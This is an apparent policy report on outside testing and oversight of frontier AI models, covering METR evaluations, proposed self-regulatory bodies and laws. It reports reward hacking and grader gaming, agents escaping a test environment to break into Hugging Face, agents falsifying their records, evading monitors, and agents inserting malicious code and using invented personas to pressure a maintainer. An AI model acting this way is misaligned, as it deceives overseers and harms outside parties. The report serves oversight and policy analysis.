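Even if someone else paid, AI evaluators would still depend on developers for access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny it access to the next model. This applies even to an evaluator that, like METR, limits the money it takes from developers. V in the inequality therefore includes access as well as fees, and a levy or common fund would reduce only the fees unless developers also had to give evaluators access.

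## Who tests frontier AI models now, and on what terms?

AI developers do most of the safety testing of their own models. A few outside organisations also test some of these models, usually before release and with whatever access the developer agrees to give. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, this outside testing was voluntary and involved only a few developers, and that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has.

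### The testers

A developer publishes its own results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released on 3 September, covers whether users can trick the model into giving dangerous help, how it treats users under 18, and whether it can hide its reasoning from the software that monitors it. In one test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the previous model. An outsider would not have had the material for such a test, but OpenAI both runs these tests and corrects them itself. Six days after the release, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. Later that month it revised some scores on health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

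The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for studying how models behave.

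Commercial testers tend to specialise. Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and documents could hijack Astra, and a firm called Irregular runs cybersecurity tests with Anthropic. Others work for the businesses that use AI, which makes them closer to second-party testers. One is the defence contractor Booz Allen, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Its head of AI complains that many evaluations measure only performance, and leave out things like how often a model writes code with security holes. (His company would gain if clients wanted more thorough tests.)

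Two governments have their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers have given them deeper access than most evaluators get, including some internal documents.

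The large developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes advice on good practice but does not inspect its members, so it is not a self-regulatory organisation in the sense used here. Nobody accredits AI evaluators yet, but the next section describes a plan to do so.

### What METR could check on GPT-5.6 Sol

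METR (2026) published a report in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. Through an API, METR could query the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI also filled in a questionnaire about risks and told METR about some incidents inside the company. METR doesn't say how long the evaluation took.

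METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR considers how long a skilled person would need for various software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

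| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so OpenAI supplied part of the evidence as well as the standard.

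OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in the report and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

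METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It also said that a pre-release test could not resolve this question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

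Events inside OpenAI soon showed what such a test can miss. On 26 June, the date of METR's report, AI agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and about two weeks later hundreds of agents broke into another company. Most of them ran on a research model that METR's evaluation did not cover and that OpenAI never meant to sell. This doesn't make METR's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this gap, which they call "portfolio blindness", where an auditor can be right about a company's flagship product but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

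### Who can stop a release?

A bad result from METR could have embarrassed OpenAI or changed its managers' minds, but METR had no power to stop the release. The British institute, AISI, was in a similar position with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI released the model even though AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

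Developers sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because its capabilities had increased so much. After the July break-in, OpenAI began to require models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. These are real restraints, but each company designed its own and decides when a model has passed. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its policy, and released it with stronger safeguards.

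In this arrangement, outside testers' results mostly support a judgement that the developer makes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The FAA, by contrast, keeps the final decision on an aircraft design.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers who learn only that outsiders tested a model cannot tell how thorough the testing was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not safety, so a level 4 audit could find with near certainty that a company's safeguards are very poor. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well carry out such audits.

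| Level | Time and evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, the company's written statements, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
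| 2: moderate | Months; some access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; a company's selection of only its favourable results | Problems outside the samples; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, detailed records of computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
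| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper's sample conclusions show how the levels differ. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. The auditor could say that the company had no undisclosed large training runs only at level 3.

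Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice. In their view, one of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Most outside testing falls short of level 1, since it usually examines a model once, through an API, and reveals little about how the company makes decisions. A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call the result an audit. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description fairly well.

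They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected the methods for level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on how to protect trade secrets and standardised their tests. They thought level 3 would be possible by early 2027 at best and level 4 by late 2027, both only with heavy investment.

The higher levels are difficult partly for technical reasons. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs a reliable account of all the computing power a company uses, and nobody yet knows how to produce one that a determined company could not falsify. Full access to a model also includes its weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic and AISI have tried one version of software that lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets,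 but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The institutions needed for levels 3 and 4 are also missing. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body must read the unredacted reports. Level 4 borrows from arms control because it is meant for an agreement between the United States and China in which neither side would trust the other. Auditors might destroy samples of chips to check for tampering.

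Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. One very uncertain guess is that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Leading developers can afford this, but they may not want to give outsiders so much access, and few people have the skills to use it.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI agreed to let METR look into the Hugging Face incident.

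METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on 26 August 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last question and chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

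Under these terms, METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. An aviation accident investigator would consider these questions central.

OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. That amount alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so the team could not query it, and it could not search the company's systems directly. On its first visit, the team worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected. METR could not require OpenAI to provide more, but OpenAI cooperated when METR pointed out the limits of this sample, eventually supplying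 a much fuller set that brought the total to about 1,300.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their reasoning shows they recognised it as outside their assigned task. Roughly 95 per cent ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

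The test had encouraged this because, by its designers' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Some agents also tried falsifying their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

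METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its inquiry. It had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule it out.

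OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private version had more than a hundred, and it cut some details of how the research model was trained. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text. The report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account in advance and did not check its claims.

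One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The comparison is fair, since Boeing takes part in the board's investigations but does not choose the questions or edit the report. Still, METR's inquiry corrected the public account of the agents' motives within weeks, and OpenAI allowed it although no law required the company to do so.

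In September OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting such incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill.

### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

The White House wants the AI industry to find ways to police itself, so the companies' choice of outside evaluators matters a great deal. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently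 joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small world, and that people who have worked at the developers are well placed to evaluate models. The nuclear industry makes a similar argument for borrowing inspectors from other plants.

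METR's reply addresses money and the timing of one appointment, but doubt about impartiality remains because a spouse's career can matter to an investigator before any appointment is official. However, there is no evidence that the spouse's career affected the findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI.

The contract terms are a bigger problem than the personal ties. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it knew its inquiry might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator without personal ties to the industry would face the same pressure if it also needed developers' permission.

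The alternatives to METR have their own conflicts of interest. Commercial testers depend on clients' fees. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. American accountants once ran similar peer reviews, but these developers are fierce rivals, so their reviews might be too harsh rather than too lenient.

### When the test itself does harm

An AI agent with an internet connection can act on the outside world during its test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened to a government tester. In July 2026, the institute ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out the most the models could do.

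In ten of the runs, agents took actions that the test did not call for against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

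The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security staff noticed it on 28 July because of unusual traffic leaving the network. They stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, much like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test.

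Anthropic had a similar problem with Irregular, a commercial tester. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the working systems of outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet. Such failures are rare, but they will keep occurring because developers now run so many of these tests.

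AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. Making every task solvable may not be enough, because in some runs the agent exceeded its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Testers therefore need technical barriers that work even when a model ignores its limits. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident, so one of the few organisations able to test these models would be reviewing another.

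## What self-regulatory body are AI companies planning?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a self-regulatory organisation that would write rules for testing frontier models and decide which outside examiners are qualified. Their existing joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, only gives advice. The plan included federal supervision when it became public in July 2026, but by September the companies were going ahead without that supervision.

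### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. On 14 July, he called on the United States to create a standards body similar to FINRA, with federal oversight, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and have to compete with AI companies for staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

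The body would first choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

Developers would hand over a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

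Hassabis wanted the body to update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually have tests that developers could not see in advance, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. (Some carmakers tuned their cars to a test by strengthening only the side that IIHS crashed.) He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

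Thirty days is a short time for a review, given that Brundage and colleagues allow weeks to a few months for a level 1 audit, the least thorough of their four levels. A review tied to release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### How the federal part fell away

The government already had a weaker version of early access. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days.

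Rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broadly agreed on outside testing before release. All three also wanted a US-led body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

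Within days the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, three AI policy specialists wrote in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and officials had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer, according to Cailian Press (财联社), a Chinese financial news service, in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026).

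The AI industry also disagreed about the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). It is unclear how much his advice influenced the decision.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Representatives of the three companies had been meeting as a working group since July. On 12 September, Amodei had publicly called for AI companies to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing.

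*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information on 24 September, gives the fullest account. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Cailian Press reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about running it. Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026. Before that, he was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He would have useful contacts in the administration, but his background in technology investment would do little to persuade sceptics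 that the body was independent of the industry.

SAFA would therefore do at least two of the six jobs in the first section, setting the standard and accrediting the examiners. It may not do much testing.

In September, the companies had not yet set out SAFA's enforcement powers, as Stan points out, or the terms on which other developers could join. It was also unclear whether SAFA would run any tests itself or leave them to certified auditors and to CAISI, the government centre that already tests some models. Analysts cited by Cailian Press think SAFA's success depends on whether it can work with other AI companies and avoid duplicating the work of government agencies. The companies do not seem to have announced a launch by early December.

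### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, five days after the news about SAFA, six companies signed a separate agreement with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

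1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
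4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could give SAFA a role. The accord mentions that laws might follow but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

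Public companies already have much the same layers for their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but they did not prevent its accounting fraud. The accord has no body to inspect its assessors, as the PCAOB inspects audit firms.

The board committee could still be useful. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety staff might have taken those warnings more seriously. But its members would be directors of the company, and the reported terms do not require them to tell the public or the government what they learn.

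The outside assessment is the vaguest layer. Desai points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to do it, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its biggest risks out of the assessment. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods and limits, and have someone else review their work. She also argues that these assessments need expertise in both model behavior and company auditing, because people who know one may know little about the other.

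SAFA could supply the missing definitions if it certifies auditors as planned. Three of the six signatories would then decide who is qualified to audit them, while the other three could ignore SAFA's list and choose their own assessors.

### How much would it resemble FINRA?

Hassabis and the three companies all took FINRA as their model, but the plan has lost most of FINRA's important features since July.

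| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for firms that trade securities with the public | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Voluntary |
| Public authority above it | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Funding | Mostly fees from the industry | Mostly from the industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
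| Who does the checking | FINRA's own examiners | The body, with federal agencies, National Laboratories and outside auditors | Outside auditors; possibly others |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No release in the US, once review is compulsory | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not announced |

The lack of compulsory membership matters most, because a developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. FINRA's predecessor also began with voluntary membership, but dealers who stayed out lost their trade discounts. SAFA would need a comparable benefit that it could withhold from non-members. Large customers or insurers could create one by requiring SAFA's approval, as shops do with a heater's safety certificate.

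A public authority can also correct a self-regulator's mistakes, as the SEC can with FINRA's. If SAFA's founders wrote a weak testing standard, no outsider could order them to improve it. A developer that felt SAFA had treated it unfairly could only appeal to SAFA or go to court.

A self-regulatory body with few members also depends more on each one. FINRA has thousands of member firms and could manage without any one of them. If three companies shared SAFA's costs equally, each would provide a third of its budget, so a threat to leave would be hard to ignore. SAFA's staff would be in much the same position as the laboratory with one very valuable client, described in the section on who pays the examiner.

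One legal advantage of independence from government is that the constitutional challenges brokers have brought against FINRA would not work against a purely voluntary SAFA. Hassabis's body might have faced those challenges as soon as developers needed its approval to release a model.

### The case for going ahead

The companies can fairly say they tried to work through government first. The White House dropped its own draft, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In the meantime, even an imperfect private standard for incident reports could be useful, because each company now decides for itself what to disclose.

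A private body can also usually change its tests faster than an agency can change a regulation, which matters when models improve within months. Much of the expertise is inside the companies. Specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations are wary of industry control, but they agree that people who can test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector.

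Competition is another reason for a joint body. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to test less unless the others accept the same delay. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that shared industry practices could prevent a "race to the bottom". But they were describing practices developed alongside government oversight, which SAFA would not have. A voluntary standard also would not stop the race if an important competitor stayed out.

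Meta may be such a competitor. It signed the accord, which asks for less than Hassabis's proposal did, but Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump suggests he would not readily join SAFA. If INPO had covered only three reactor owners, an accident at any other owner's plant would still have hurt them.

### Would it shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the matter.

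His concern is reasonable even if the founders mean well. Testing has large fixed costs, and analysts cited by Cailian Press think compliance costs could become another barrier for small laboratories. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect many of them, but a small company that builds a model just above the threshold would have to meet the same requirements as Google with far less money.

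Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help to fix critical vulnerabilities found after a model's release. This would be harder for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but an open-weight developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. A standard that required such fixes might therefore exclude open-weight models altogether. There could be a good safety reason to exclude them, since a dangerous model is worse if nobody can withdraw it. But this would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models, and they would be writing the standard. The open-source seats on Hassabis's board were meant to give open-weight developers a say, but the September reports do not mention any such seats for SAFA.

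American antitrust law puts some limit on companies using standards bodies to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. They won the vote, but a maker of plastic conduit sued. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker could not escape antitrust liability merely because it had acted through a standards association.

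FINRA has some protection from antitrust law that SAFA would lack. In a 1975 case against FINRA's predecessor, the Supreme Court found restrictions on the sale of mutual funds immune from antitrust law, largely because the SEC had authority over them. Without a government supervisor, SAFA would have a much weaker claim to immunity. A published testing standard that any developer can meet would probably carry fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement to slow development would be riskier, because rivals who agree to hold back products can look like an ordinary cartel whatever their motives. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so this issue may arise in practice.

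### Five questions for the designers

In July, when federal supervision still seemed likely, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but only if its designers dealt with five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Several of these problems are harder to solve without government involvement.

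Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators with the companies and banks that pay for their own credit ratings. They would split the work into three parts with separate funding. No industry money would go towards the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the CDT. SAFA would do almost the opposite, because the companies would control the standards and leave at least some of the testing to outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues' approach seems better, since a weak standard undermines every test based on it. Funding the standards without industry money should also be affordable, because writing a standard costs far less than running the tests.

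They also want developers to promise both money and access, including access to internal models, for several years at a time. A long commitment would make evaluators less afraid of losing access after an unwelcome report.

The national security problem has no real parallel at FINRA. Tests of a frontier model may reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The proposal includes three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to help improve the tests, but would not write them. SAFA could not arrange this alone, since only the government can classify information or grant clearances.

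Other governments may not accept the judgement of an American body that American companies pay for. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They would also protect funding for assessments of issues such as privacy, because the public will not trust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear.

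Measuring how dangerous a frontier model is may be the hardest problem, since nobody has a settled way to do it. The paper therefore recommends certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, rather than a single test result that may soon be out of date. The chemical industry's disappointing experience with certified management systems should make designers cautious about certifying processes. Continuous monitoring seems more promising because it would record what models do, but it requires much deeper access than developers usually give outsiders.

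## What do laws and bills ask of outside evaluators?

No American law requires an outsider to test a frontier model before its release. A few states require audits of AI developers or are preparing for them, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to inspect models itself. Bills in Congress would go much further, but none had passed by early December.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers choose the evaluators, decide what to show them and need not publish the evaluators' reports. A developer could probably comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. The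 state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a failure to follow the published framework, but an evaluator's bad finding has no automatic consequence.

According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California trusts companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. So far, the law relies more on companies' own precautions and disclosures than on government checks.

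New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes the requirement in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as a yearly independent audit, with rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. If the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass.

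Other states are still preparing. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot. California passed two more measures in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling or performing an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to work out standards for auditors with interested groups. The bill's June version, in CalMatters' *SB 813*, gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating auditors.

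### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not itself require an outside evaluator for these models. (It uses notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that approves medical devices, only for some high-risk AI systems.)

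Developers may sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. A developer that signs agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

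The developer chooses the evaluators. Nobody licenses them, although the code calls for relevant expertise and good information security. After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards, and to the chain of thought if there is one. It may not retaliate against them for their tests or publications if they follow certain rules. At least on paper, this protection addresses the fear that evaluators will lose access after an unwelcome report.

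The European Commission's AI Office receives any available evaluators' reports along with the developer's own report on the model. If there was no outside evaluation, the developer has to justify that. A bad finding does not automatically block a release, because the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and to demand access through an API or to the source code. It can also restrict or withdraw the model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The value of these powers depends on whether the AI Office has enough people who can use them. No American law in force gives a regulator comparable powers over a frontier model.

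### Where the idea of licensed verifiers comes from

Most of the American bills that rely on private evaluators draw on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. They proposed a middle way between government regulators, who tend to be slow and short of expertise, and companies that regulate themselves.

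In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and leaves the method to private regulators. It licenses several regulators, and each company must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome. The government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fall short. Clark and Hadfield's worked example was commercial drones, where an attacker might fool the AI with doctored inputs.

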